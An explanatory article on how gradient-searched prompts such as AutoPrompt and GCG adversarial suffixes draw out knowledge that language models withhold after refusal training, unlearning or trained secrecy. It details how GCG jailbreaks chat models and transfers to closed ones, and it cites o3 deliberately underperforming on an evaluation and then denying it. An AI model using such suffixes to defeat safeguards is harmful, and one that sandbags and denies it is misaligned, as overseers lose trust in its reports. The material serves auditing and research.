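# Adversarial suffixes and jailbreak prompts as probes for content a language model withholds

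## What does it mean for a model to withhold something it knows?

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Its developer trains it on a large body of writing, and many of the facts, instructions and passages in that writing leave a trace in the model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. Further training turns the program into an assistant that answers most questions but can decline others even when it holds the answer. *Withheld content* is information that a model demonstrably holds but does not give in reply to a direct question, and *elicitation* is any procedure meant to get the model to reveal it.

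*AutoPrompt* (2020) generated prompts automatically to probe what a model knows. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) published greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a search method that gets models to answer requests they would otherwise refuse. The two algorithms are closely related, so a tool built to break safeguards can also help to find out what a model has stored.

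### Tokens, loss and gradient

A model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words, word fragments and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, $x_1,\dots,x_n$, it computes the probability that each vocabulary entry comes next, $p(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n})$. The surrounding software picks a token, usually with some randomness, appends it and runs the model again. Because of the randomness, the model can answer the same question correctly one time and incorrectly the next.

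Suppose someone wants to know how close a model is to giving a particular answer. They fix a *target string*, the words they want at the start of the model's reply, and multiply the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with everything before it in view. The negative logarithm of that product is the *loss*:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(\text{target}\mid\text{prompt})$$

A low loss means the model gives the target a high probability. In a made-up example, the prompt is "Australia's capital is" and the target is "Canberra", which the vocabulary splits into "Can" and "berra". If the model gives "Can" a probability of 0.2 and then "berra" 0.9, the product is 0.18 and the loss is about 1.71. If changing the prompt to "Australia's capital, which is not Sydney, is" raises "Can" to 0.6 and leaves "berra" at 0.9, the product becomes 0.54 and the loss falls to about 0.62, with no change to the model's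 weights.

Trying every possible change to a prompt would take far too long, so a search uses the *gradient* of the loss to narrow the choice. For each position in the prompt, the gradient has one entry per vocabulary token, which estimates how the loss would change if that token were put there. A large negative entry marks a promising swap. The estimate assumes the loss changes linearly, but a real swap jumps from one token to another, so the search still has to run the model on the promising candidates and compare their actual losses. The tokens it chooses and inserts are called *trigger tokens*.

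The formula doesn't refer to truth, so a search would run just as well with "Sydney" as its target, and with enough freedom over the prompt it might succeed.

### Why a model fails to answer

A model may fail to give a fact because it never learned it, because the question is poorly suited to it, or because training has made the model suppress the answer. These cases can look alike in the model's outputs.

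It is harder than it sounds to show that a model does not know a fact. The clean test would be to train a model from scratch on a corpus that provably omits the fact, but *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) notes that most researchers cannot afford this. The paper instead uses TOFU, a benchmark for testing whether models can forget, which contains biographies of fictitious authors nobody had written about before. All ten models it examined scored 0% on questions about them. If a model has not trained on those biographies, no prompt can recover their contents, though the model may well make up an answer and state it confidently.

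Badly worded questions are common, and they were the original reason researchers searched for prompts. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) noted that a model may fill the blank correctly more reliably in "Obama worked as a _" than in "Obama is a _ by profession". They concluded that any one prompt gives only a lower bound on a model's knowledge. By improving prompts and combining several of them, they raised accuracy on a standard set of factual blanks from 31.1% to 39.6%.

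Much larger models still have the problem. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes facts a model has *encoded* from facts it *knows*. A model encodes a fact if it supplies the fact correctly in more than half of its gradable responses when shown the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. It knows the fact only if it also correctly answers four separate questions, two of which run in the reverse direction. For example, a model may be able to say that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail to name the band that played its first gig there. Across 2,150 facts, GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoded 95–98% but could not recall 25–33% without "thinking", meaning without producing intermediate steps before the answer. One wrong answer out of four counts as a failure to recall, so the models may still answer some questions about those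 facts correctly. Because the models encoded nearly all the facts, a wrong answer from a strong model is weak evidence of ignorance.

Knowledge can also show inside a model without ever reaching its output. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge by ranking. For a question $q$, form every pair of a correct answer $a$ and a plausible wrong answer $\tilde a$, and call the set of pairs $\Omega$. Given a method $S$ for scoring answers, the model's knowledge of the question is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

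$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega}\mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\right]$$

An *external* scoring method uses only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens. An *internal* one may also use the model's *hidden states*, the intermediate numbers it computes before those probabilities. If the best internal score clearly beats every external score, the model has hidden knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues tested three models of seven to nine billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. Internal scores were on average 40% higher than external ones in relative terms, ranging from 14% for a Llama model to 57% for a Gemma model. For 9% of the questions, the internal method ranked the true answer above all wrong ones even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

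Nobody had set out to make those models hide record labels, so a gap between what a model holds and what it expresses can arise without any suppression. The internal score comes from a small classifier that the researchers trained on about 2,000 other questions. It shows only that the hidden states carry enough information to recognise a right answer, which is a weaker ability than stating one.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies a real case of suppression in the strict sense, in models that Chinese developers train to censor politically sensitive topics. When asked about the Tiananmen Square protests, for example, the Qwen3 models often refuse, deflect or assert something false, so a model can withhold what it knows while still giving an answer. But they sometimes answer correctly and in detail, which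 is hard to explain if they lack the knowledge. A model with no information about the "Goddess of Democracy" statue is unlikely to name it by luck as a symbol of the protests. The researchers preferred questions that the models sometimes answer truthfully to questions that they always refuse, so their argument is weakest for topics on which a model never gives a true answer.

### Ways of withholding

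*Refusal training* is the most familiar way to make a model withhold content. Developers *fine-tune* the model, which means they continue its training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, so that it refuses requests for objectionable material. Zou and colleagues describe such measures as after-the-fact repairs to a model that can already produce the material. Political censorship works similarly, except that the model may give a false answer instead of refusing.

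*Unlearning* is further training or editing meant to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) lists motives including privacy, copyright, hazardous knowledge, and European and Californian law on the right to have personal data deleted. The developer divides the training data into a *forget set* and a *retain set* and tries to make the model behave as though it had been trained only on the retain set. Three methods recur in the literature.

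- *Gradient ascent* runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set, raising the loss on each text that the model should lose.
- *Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) treats each forget-set answer as a rejected response and lowers its probability relative to the original model, with a push that fades once the answer has become unlikely, so that the model's other abilities collapse far more slowly than under gradient ascent.
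- *Representation misdirection* (RMU) steers the model's hidden states on forget-set text towards a random direction at one intermediate layer, while a second term in the loss holds its states on other text close to where they were.

Unlearning can remove too much or too little. A model that replies "I don't know" to everything has in a sense forgotten the forget set, but it is useless. A model that keeps its general abilities and fails only on the forget set looks like a success, but it may have lost the knowledge or may only be suppressing it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which uses 4,157 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, says that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge needed for misuse. This inference is sensible for an unmodified model, but it is much less secure after training designed to lower the score, because suppression would lower the score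 too. Peleg and colleagues raise this objection to every test that examines only outputs, and attacks on unlearned models have recovered some of the content.

In *trained secrecy*, a model keeps using a fact but denies knowing it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained such models in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. One of them gives hints about the word "gold" but never says it. To check that it had learned the secret, the researchers asked it for hints about any word. It chose "gold" far more often than the model they had started from, and about as often as a model with the secret written in its prompt. Few other cases give such firm grounds for saying that a model knows something, because here the model's behavior shows the knowledge.

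A *system prompt* is text that an operator places before the conversation to set a chatbot's role and rules, sometimes with an instruction to keep that text confidential. There is no doubt that the model has this text, because it is in the model's input rather than its weights. The difficulty here is that an outsider cannot easily tell whether a recovered version is accurate. In a similar laboratory setup, Cywiński and colleagues made a model that obeys an instruction written in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, but does not reveal the instruction.

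Models also memorise some of their training text word for word. Zhang and colleagues mention social security numbers and passages from the Harry Potter novels among the text a model could output. A developer can train a model not to recite such text, and the model then withholds the exact wording. It may still summarise a chapter and discuss its characters, so asking about the plot would not show whether it has memorised the sentences.

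### Tools, access and the people who use them

An *adversarial suffix* is a sequence of trigger tokens added after the user's request, which is left unchanged. The target string is usually an affirmative opening such as "Sure, here is", followed by a restatement of the request. Zou and colleagues reason that if this becomes the model's most likely opening, the model will probably continue and comply.

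*Prefill* reaches the same position without a search. The person writes the first words of the model's answer, and the model continues from there. This began as a convenience, and Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommends it for skipping preambles and enforcing a data format. Claude 4.6 and later models do not support it, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note from a firm whose software passes requests to Claude. Anyone who runs a model on their own machine can still use prefill.

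A *jailbreak* is any input that gets a model to produce content it was trained to refuse. Many jailbreaks are scenarios that people invent to mislead the model, but a suffix that overcomes a refusal is also a jailbreak. The term fits unlearned models less well, since they may have no refusal to overcome.

Which of these tools someone can use depends on their access to the model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls a setting *white-box* if the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters, and *black-box* if the attacker can only send queries. Computing a gradient requires white-box access. However, a suffix found on one model may still work on another that it wasn't optimised for, an effect known as *transfer*, so gradient methods can sometimes be used against black-box systems. Black-box access also varies between systems. Cywiński and colleagues count prefill as black-box,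 along with a variant in which the model continues a half-written message from the user, but a public chat window may offer neither.

Auditors use adversarial suffixes and jailbreak prompts to find out whether a model conceals something that matters for its safety. Cywiński and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 deliberately underperformed on a fictional evaluation and then denied it, and they note that outside auditors generally get only black-box access to a model before its release. Developers use the same tools to test their own work. Peleg and colleagues ran GCG, the suffix search that Zou and colleagues had published as an attack, against unlearned models to see how much of the removed knowledge they could recover. A rights holder may want to know whether a model still contains a book or a personal record. Auditors and rights holders need to know whether the model remembered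 an answer or worked it out on the spot, which doesn't matter to an attacker who only wants a usable answer.

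## How does AutoPrompt find prompts that draw out knowledge?

AutoPrompt's search grew out of work on making text classifiers fail. A text classifier sorts passages into categories, such as world news and business. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) looked for the smallest edits that would make a classifier miscategorize a passage. Changing one letter of "mood" in a news item about Soweto's hundredth birthday moved the classifier from 57% confidence in "World" to 95% confidence in "Sci/Tech".

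Instead of testing every letter at every position, HotFlip runs the classifier once on the original text and computes the gradient of the loss $J$ once. The estimated effect of changing the character at position $i$ from $a$ to $b$ is then

$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

The two terms are the gradient's entries for the new character and the old one, so a single gradient is enough to estimate the effect of every possible swap. To make the classifier err, the attacker picks the swap with the largest estimated rise in loss. Ebrahimi and colleagues combined several edits using a *beam search*, which keeps the ten best partial solutions at each step. By changing at most a tenth of the characters, they made the classifier err with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of the test items.

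HotFlip tailors each edit to one passage. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for short sequences that would cause the same error on any input. Their search starts from filler, such as "the" repeated, averages the gradient over a batch of inputs, and swaps tokens to lower the loss for a chosen wrong answer. They found that using the gradient to shortlist several tokens and then computing the actual loss for each works much better than simply taking the token the gradient ranks first. AutoPrompt keeps this step.

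Their most striking result was on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where a model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. Putting one trigger word in front of the second sentence cut accuracy on the entailment pairs from 89.94% to 0.55%. The trigger words also lowered accuracy on a model that the search had not used.

These triggers worked because of word patterns in the dataset. One of the strongest was an ordinary negative word, which had the closest statistical link to the "contradiction" label of any word in SNLI's second sentences. The models had learned to treat it as a sign of contradiction almost regardless of the rest of the sentence. Wallace and colleagues also picked words using the dataset's statistics, without a gradient search, and three of these words each brought one model's entailment accuracy below 4%.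 The gradient search had therefore found something the models had learned, although it was a faulty shortcut and not a fact.

### The LAMA test

AutoPrompt uses the same kind of search to raise the probability of correct answers. Its main test is LAMA, a collection of fill-in-the-blank sentences from *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* by Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019). They say a model knows a fact, such as Dante's birthplace, if it correctly fills the blank in "Dante was born in _". The best model they tested was BERT, which was trained to restore hidden words from the text on both sides.

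The largest part of LAMA covers 41 relations from the Wikidata database, such as "place of birth" and "record label", with up to 1,000 facts each. Petroni and colleagues wrote one sentence by hand for each relation and kept only facts whose answer is a single token. The usual score is *precision-at-1*, the share of facts for which the model ranks the right word first, averaged over the relations.

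The smaller version of BERT scored 31.1%. Always giving the most common answer for each relation would score 22.03%, so BERT could have earned much of its score by guessing common answers. The score also doesn't count near misses. BERT had the right word among its top ten for about 60% of the facts.

Jiang and colleagues raised the score by rewording the sentences. They searched Wikipedia for phrases that join known subjects to known answers, and they made paraphrases by translating prompts into German and back. Their archive of prompts is known as LPAQA. With one prompt per relation, paraphrases of the hand-written sentences gave their best score on the smaller BERT, 34.1%, while the Wikipedia phrases alone reached 31.4%. Small changes in wording sometimes had a large effect. For example, replacing "plays in _ position" with "plays at _ position" raised accuracy on that relation by 23.2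 percentage points.

Jiang and colleagues also tried to choose prompts using gradients, but they gave up because the search was unstable and often produced unnatural English. A year later, the AutoPrompt team, which included Wallace, got such a search to work and accepted the unnatural English.

### The search, step by step

For fact retrieval, *AutoPrompt* uses a template with three parts: the subject, then five or seven trigger tokens, then the blank. The trigger tokens are the same for every fact in a relation. If the relation is "capital of a country", the same five tokens have to lead from "France" to "Paris" and from "Japan" to "Tokyo". (The name can cause confusion, because Liu, Zhang and colleagues also called an unrelated 2025 tool for testing image generators *AutoPrompt*.)

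At the start, every trigger token is a mask token, the marker that stands for a blank in BERT's input. The program takes a batch of training facts, puts each subject into the template, and measures the log-probability that the model gives to the right answer. It then computes the gradient of that log-probability with respect to the *embedding* of one trigger token, which is the list of numbers that represents the token at the model's input. Every token $w$ in the vocabulary gets a score, the dot product of its own embedding and the gradient:

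$$\text{score}(w) = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\,\nabla \log p(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt})$$

A high score means putting $w$ in this position should make the right answer more likely. If the score is based on a loss instead, the search favors large negative values.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the gradient is $(0.5, -1.0)$ and the vocabulary offers three candidates:

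- $(1, 0)$ scores $0.5 \times 1 + (-1.0) \times 0 = 0.5$.
- $(0, -1)$ scores $0.5 \times 0 + (-1.0) \times (-1) = 1.0$.
- $(-1, 1)$ scores $0.5 \times (-1) + (-1.0) \times 1 = -1.5$.

Strictly, the estimated gain from a swap is the new token's score minus the current token's score. If the current token has the embedding $(1, 1)$, it scores $-0.5$, and the estimated gains are 1.0, 1.5 and $-1.0$. The formula leaves out this subtraction because it shifts every candidate's score by the same amount and so doesn't change their order.

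The program keeps the $k$ highest-scoring tokens and tests each one exactly by putting it into the prompt and running the model. Suppose $k$ is 2, so $(-1, 1)$ drops out, and the right answer currently has a log-probability of $-2.0$. If the tests give $-1.8$ with $(0, -1)$ and $-1.3$ with $(1, 0)$, the real gains are 0.2 and 0.7, and the program picks $(1, 0)$ even though its estimate was lower. Because the scores are only linear estimates, the shortlist can also leave out a token that would have done well.

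The shortlist saves a great deal of computing. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, so testing all of them at one position would take about 30,000 runs per batch. Scoring them by gradient takes about as much computing as one forward and one backward run of the model, and testing the shortlist exactly adds $k$ more runs. In the experiments on classifying film reviews, $k$ was 10 or 100.

The program repeats this over many rounds. In each round, it shortlists tokens using one batch of facts and runs the exact tests on another, so that a token isn't chosen merely because it suits the first batch. It then measures the prompt on *development data*, which are facts not used to choose swaps. After the last round, it returns the prompt that did best on the development data. The final score comes from a separate set of facts not used in the search.

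Some tasks have no single correct word. For film reviews, the researchers needed words that would count as "positive" or "negative" when the model put them in the blank. They trained a small classifier to predict a review's label from the model's hidden state at the blank, then used it to find the vocabulary words most typical of each label. The model's probability for "positive" is the sum of its probabilities for the positive words. With these words and a prompt found by the search, RoBERTa, a larger model of the same type as BERT, classified 91.4% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% with a hand-written prompt. RoBERTa fine-tuned for the task reached 96.7%.

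### What the search recovered

To find prompts for LAMA, the researchers gathered up to 1,000 training facts for each of the 41 relations and removed any that appeared in the test. With seven trigger tokens, the smaller BERT reached a precision-at-1 of 43.34%, compared with 31.10% for the hand-written prompts and 34.10% for the best single prompts from Jiang and colleagues. AutoPrompt also beat their combinations of up to 30 prompts by about four points while using only one prompt per relation. The number of trigger tokens made little difference; five gave 42.94%.

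The average conceals large differences between relations. The scores below are for five trigger tokens.

| Hand-written prompt | Hand-written (%) | Jiang and colleagues (%) | AutoPrompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X plays _ music | 0.75 | 16.76 | 55.42 |
| X is affiliated with the _ religion | 0.63 | 59.83 | 75.26 |
| X is located in _ (continent) | 25.44 | 18.56 | 70.36 |
| X was born in _ | 21.08 | 20.87 | 19.92 |
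| X is the capital of _ | 73.93 | 59.83 | 40.17 |

The continent row suggests that much of the gain comes from making the question clearer. LAMA uses the sentence "X is located in _" for four different relations, including continent and country, so "Bailey Peninsula is located in _" doesn't show whether the answer should be a continent or a country. Trigger tokens that the search has fitted to continents can supply that information. Similarly, the tokens for a player's position in a team made no grammatical sense but included "striker" and "defensive". In these cases, the model's earlier errors are weak evidence about whether it had stored the fact.

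AutoPrompt's search helps less when the hand-written prompt is already clear. Its prompts did slightly worse than the hand-written ones on places of birth and much worse on "X is the capital of _". Capitals also had the fewest training facts of any relation, 310, but results for official languages improved with only 311.

A second experiment tested whether the model's answers came from stored facts or from the text it was given. The researchers put a sentence stating the fact before the prompt and searched for new trigger tokens. BERT then gave the right answer for 90.73% of the facts, compared with 57.95% for a system built to extract facts from sentences. Next, the researchers replaced the answer in each sentence with a random alternative and counted the alternative as correct. For example, they changed the actor Ryo Kase's birthplace from Yokohama to Yorkshire. Even after they repeated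 the search on the altered sentences, BERT's accuracy fell to 56.43% and RoBERTa's fell from 60.33% to 28.95%, while the extraction system's was almost unchanged at 58.81%.

The researchers concluded that much of BERT's original accuracy came from facts it had already learned. The comparison with the extraction system supports this, since that system had no such background and its accuracy did not fall on the false sentences. But a wrong answer on an altered sentence doesn't always mean that the model gave the true fact instead. For example, after a sentence that put the guitarist Alex Lifeson in Aerosmith instead of his real band, Rush, RoBERTa answered "Kiss".

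### Is the score a lower bound on knowledge?

Like Jiang and colleagues, *AutoPrompt* treats a prompting score as a lower bound on what a model knows. Petroni and colleagues had already made this argument by comparing a model to a conventional database. If a relation is stored as "works-for", a user who queries "is-working-for" gets nothing back, even though the data is there. Similarly, a model should know at least as much as its best score with any prompt indicates. On this reading, BERT held more facts than earlier tests had found.

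A lower bound on what models know is a poor basis for ranking them. On the facts whose answers are single tokens in both vocabularies, RoBERTa scored 40.01% and BERT 45.23%, although RoBERTa has more than three times as many parameters. The researchers were surprised but did not conclude that RoBERTa knows less, and they noted that its prompts tended to contain more irrelevant words. Jiang and colleagues also found that the gap between two models changed with the prompts. ERNIE, which has added information about named entities, led BERT by one point with the hand-written sentences and by 4.2 points with better ones.

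Wording still affects scores on recent models. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), rewording only the wrong options in a multiple-choice science test lowered accuracy by about 12 to 13% for models of one, three and eight billion parameters. Frontier models in the same paper were also sensitive to phrasing.

The lower-bound argument also assumes that a right answer reflects knowledge of the particular fact. This assumption is less secure because some answers are easy to guess. LAMA asks where the London Jazz Festival takes place, and more than half of its answers for "native language" are French. To limit the effect of common answers, Jiang and colleagues also computed accuracy separately for each distinct answer and averaged the results. A model that always gives the most common answer scores only 2.2% on this stricter measure. Their best combination of prompts raised the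 smaller BERT from 22.8% to 26.6%, a gain of 3.8 points, compared with 8.5 on the ordinary measure. AutoPrompt's fact-retrieval results use the ordinary measure, so better guessing may account for some of its gain too.

A search that uses training data can put answers into the prompt. If most of the training answers for a relation were "French", the search could insert "French" as a trigger token, making the model more likely to output it. To prevent this, the researchers barred the search from using proper nouns or any word that appeared as an answer in the training facts.

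The ban stops the most direct form of cheating. A short prompt also can't list the answers to hundreds of separate facts, because seven tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 hold only about 104 bits of information ($7 \times \log_2 30{,}000$). But it can still push the model towards a few common answers, using ordinary words that don't name them. The AutoPrompt researchers observed that, when the training data was unbalanced, their prompts often just raised the probability of the most common label. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (2021) later showed that optimised prompts can learn answers from their training data.

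### Where the method fails

AutoPrompt did little better than chance on two further tasks, QQP (judging whether two questions mean the same thing) and RTE (judging whether one passage follows from another). Hand-written prompts also failed. The researchers declined to conclude that BERT lacks these abilities, which is consistent with their view that prompting gives a lower bound on what a model knows. On that view, even a long search that fails doesn't show that the knowledge is missing.

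An optimised prompt can also do worse than a hand-written one. Ushio, Camacho-Collados and Schockaert (2021), in *Distilling Relation Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, wanted a model to recognise analogies, such as that a barista is to coffee as a baker is to bread. They compared the best of five hand-written templates with prompts found by AutoPrompt. The hand-written template scored higher on all five sets of analogy questions, for example 70.6% against 62.3% on questions from the SAT, an American university admissions test. They fine-tuned the model after choosing each prompt, so the scores reflect both what it already knew and what it learned afterwards.

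The search is greedy, so it keeps the best single swap at each step and can miss a combination of tokens that would work better together. The researchers say this sometimes makes their method brittle. The prompts are also hard to interpret, and finding them can be slow. For the film reviews, the settings search took two days on eight graphics processors.

AutoPrompt needs labelled data, meaning a set of questions with their correct answers, and this requirement matters most for anyone trying to recover withheld content. Such a set is easy to assemble for capitals or record labels, and the researcher can then use the resulting prompt on unchecked facts of the same kind. It is much harder to assemble for one-off information, such as a secret word or a hidden instruction, because there may be no similar examples to learn from.

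These experiments used BERT and RoBERTa, which were pretrained on ordinary text and had not been trained to refuse questions, forget facts or withhold information. When a hand-written sentence failed and a searched prompt succeeded, the obstacle had been the wording. The results therefore don't show how well such a search works against a model trained to withhold an answer. Zou and colleagues took up that problem with GCG, which doesn't require knowing the answer in advance because its target is an affirmative opening to the response.

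## How did suffix search become a jailbreak method?

With GCG's affirmative target, an attacker no longer needed to know the answer. But jailbreaking a chat model also required a stronger search than AutoPrompt's, because refusal training makes a cooperative reply very unlikely at the start of the search. Work on improving the search came before the affirmative target.

### Searches between AutoPrompt and GCG

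Training a neural network adjusts its weights in small steps, using the gradient to choose the direction. A prompt can't be adjusted this way because there is nothing halfway between two tokens. Two methods from this period, GBDA and PEZ, get around this by searching over continuous values that don't have to correspond to tokens, then converting the result back into tokens.

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, built GBDA to fool text classifiers. Instead of one prompt, it adjusts a table of numbers $\Theta$ with a row for each position and a column for each vocabulary token. At every step it turns each row into a set of weights that add up to one:

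$$\tilde\pi_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left((\Theta_{ij}+g_{ij})/T\right)}{\sum_{v}\exp\left((\Theta_{iv}+g_{iv})/T\right)}$$

Here $g_{ij}$ is random noise and $T$ is a temperature. The model receives a blend of embeddings at each position, for example 70% of "Paris" and 30% of "Rome". Because the blend changes smoothly with $\Theta$, ordinary gradient descent works. As $T$ falls towards zero, each blend approaches a single token. At the end, the program draws real tokens using the probabilities in the table and checks whether they work. Some draws fail because the search optimised blends rather than real prompts, so the program draws several times. On a news-sorting task, GBDA cut BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5%.

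*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) introduced PEZ, which keeps a list of embeddings that don't have to match real tokens. At each step, PEZ finds the real token nearest to each embedding, computes the gradient at those real tokens, and uses it to update the original embeddings. It replaces the embeddings with real tokens only at the end.

A one-dimensional example shows why PEZ keeps the free copy. Suppose one token is at 0, another is at 1, and each gradient step moves 0.2 to the right. A method that returns to the nearest token after every step moves to 0.2 and goes back to 0 each time. PEZ adds the steps together in the free copy, which reaches 0.6 after three steps. The nearest token is then the one at 1, so the prompt changes. Wen and colleagues used PEZ mainly to find short text prompts that describe a picture. For one image, it recovered the words "milkyway"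 and "campfire", the picture's two main elements.

ARCA, a method Jones and colleagues also published in 2023, is closer to AutoPrompt. As Zou and colleagues describe it, AutoPrompt computes the gradient only at the current token, whereas ARCA also computes it at several possible replacements. This makes the shortlist less dependent on a single linear estimate. Jones and colleagues optimised a set of three-token prompts on GPT-2 to produce toxic text, and roughly half of them also worked on davinci-002, a larger OpenAI model.

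None of these methods reliably overcame refusal training. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier paper that tried automatic search against chat models and reported that the search couldn't produce reliable attacks.

### A target that leaves the answer open

To illustrate GCG, suppose a developer has trained a chatbot never to name Australia's capital. The user's request is "Tell me the capital of Australia", and the target string is "Sure, here is the capital of Australia". "Canberra" appears in neither, so the person running the search doesn't need to know it. If the model starts its reply with the target and then adds "Canberra", it has supplied the name itself. The loss would be just as low if it added "Sydney" instead.

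Zou and colleagues considered using a complete answer as the target but rejected it for two reasons. A request usually has many acceptable answers, and the chosen one may be less natural for the model than another. A complete answer would also make the suffix specific to one request, and they wanted a suffix that would work on many.

"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" also considers a much shorter target, only the first word, "Sure". But a suffix can make "Sure" likely by changing the subject, for example by telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke. Repeating the request in the target rules this out, because the model then has to begin its response on the requested topic.

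Written out, the search changes only the suffix tokens, whose positions form the set $\mathcal{I}$, and looks for the choice that minimises the loss on the target $x^{\star}$:

$$\min_{x_{\mathcal{I}}}\; -\log p\left(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n}\right)$$

The prompt $x_{1:n}$ is the model's full input, including the system prompt and the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. $H$ is the number of tokens in the target.

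### The search, step by step

GCG starts from an arbitrary suffix, such as a row of exclamation marks, and repeats five steps.

1. Run the model on the full prompt and compute the gradient of the loss at every suffix position.
2. At each position, shortlist the $k$ tokens with the largest negative gradient.
3. Make $B$ copies of the suffix. In each copy, choose one position at random and replace its token with a random choice from that position's shortlist.
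4. Run the model on every copy and compute the actual losses.
5. Keep the copy with the lowest loss as the new suffix.

GCG's gradient scores are the same as AutoPrompt's. Zou and colleagues take the gradient with respect to a *one-hot vector*, a list with a one for the current token and zeros for all the others, and by the chain rule this gradient equals AutoPrompt's dot products. The methods differ in step 3, where AutoPrompt tests replacements only at one position chosen in advance, while GCG draws its tests from all positions.

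Suppose a suffix has three tokens and a loss of 2.4. The best swap at the first position would lower the loss to 2.3, at the second to 1.6, and at the third to 2.2. If AutoPrompt has picked the first position, it can lower the loss only to 2.3 in this round. GCG can reach 1.6 if its random sample includes the best swap at the second position.

The random sample often misses the best swap. With 20 positions and a shortlist of 256 tokens at each, there are 5,120 possible swaps, and a sample of 512 has about a 9.5% chance of containing any particular one. Testing all of them would take ten times as much computation per step. The sample only needs to contain a good swap, and one it misses may still be available in the next round.

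GCG also accepts the best copy even when it is worse than the current suffix. The loss can therefore rise from one step to the next, which sometimes lets the search escape a local minimum where it would have stayed stuck if it accepted only improvements.

Zou and colleagues search for one suffix that works on many requests by adding up the requests' losses. Each training request has its own target. The program scales down large gradients so that no single request dominates, then combines the gradients from all the requests and makes its shortlists. The search starts with one request and adds the next only when the current suffix works on all the earlier ones, which worked better than using them all from the start. The program can also add losses across several models, provided they share a vocabulary.

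### The 2023 comparison

Zou and colleagues built a benchmark called AdvBench to test the method. One half has 500 harmful strings, averaging 16 tokens, and an attempt succeeds if the model outputs the string exactly. The other half has 500 instructions that chat models normally refuse, which the paper calls harmful behaviors. An attempt on one of these succeeds if the model makes a reasonable effort to comply, and deciding this can require human judgement.

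The researchers compared GCG with AutoPrompt, PEZ and GBDA on two open models, Vicuna-7B and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each method optimised 20 tokens over 500 steps. GCG and AutoPrompt tested 512 candidates per step, or about 256,000 evaluations in all. The figures below are success rates in per cent. For the held-out behaviors columns, the researchers optimised one suffix on 25 instructions and tested it on 100 others.

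| Method | Exact strings, Vicuna | Exact strings, Llama-2 | Held-out behaviors, Vicuna | Held-out behaviors, Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88 | 57 | 98 | 84 |
| AutoPrompt | 25 | 3 | 98 | 35 |
| PEZ | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| GBDA | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

AutoPrompt did exactly as well as GCG against Vicuna on held-out behaviors. Vicuna is easy to jailbreak, so a better search made little difference. GCG's advantage from searching all positions shows on the harder tasks.

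The comparison is less even than the shared settings suggest. With one position and a shortlist of 256, AutoPrompt had only 256 different swaps to test, so it couldn't make full use of a batch of 512. PEZ and GBDA don't test candidates in batches, so the researchers optimised 16 prompts in parallel for each method and kept the best. Still, the gap between AutoPrompt's 3% and GCG's 57% is large, given that at most half of AutoPrompt's batch was wasted.

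The exact-string results are weak evidence of what the models had stored. In that test, the 20 tokens chosen by the search made up the entire user message, and the target strings were shorter on average. A prompt of this length has room to spell out much of the string or push the model towards it word by word. Success therefore shows that the search can control the model's output, but not that it recovered something the model had stored.

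The behavior results come closer to elicitation because the target text ends before the content begins, leaving the model to produce the content itself. But the scoring rule requires only a reasonable attempt, so wrong instructions can pass.

Surprisingly, suffixes optimised for a single instruction on Llama-2 worked on that instruction only 56% of the time, while the shared suffix worked on 84% of instructions it wasn't trained on. If the loss reliably predicted success, the single-instruction suffixes should have done better. A likely explanation is that a search on one instruction can lower the loss with tokens that produce the right opening but don't make the model continue with the answer, and that training on 25 instructions at once eliminates such tokens.

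### Do suffixes transfer?

To use GCG against a closed model, an attacker has to optimise a suffix on open models and hope it transfers, which in 2023 it sometimes did. Zou and colleagues optimised a suffix on versions of Vicuna and Guanaco, two open chat models, and tried it on 388 new instructions. It succeeded on 47.4% of them with GPT-3.5 (compared with 1.8% when asking directly), 29.1% with GPT-4 (8.0%), 36.1% with Google's PaLM-2 (0%) and 1.8% with Claude 2 (0%).

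The paper also reports higher figures, such as 86.6% for GPT-3.5, by counting an instruction as a success if any of several suffixes worked. All of these models are now obsolete, and the researchers warned the companies before publishing.

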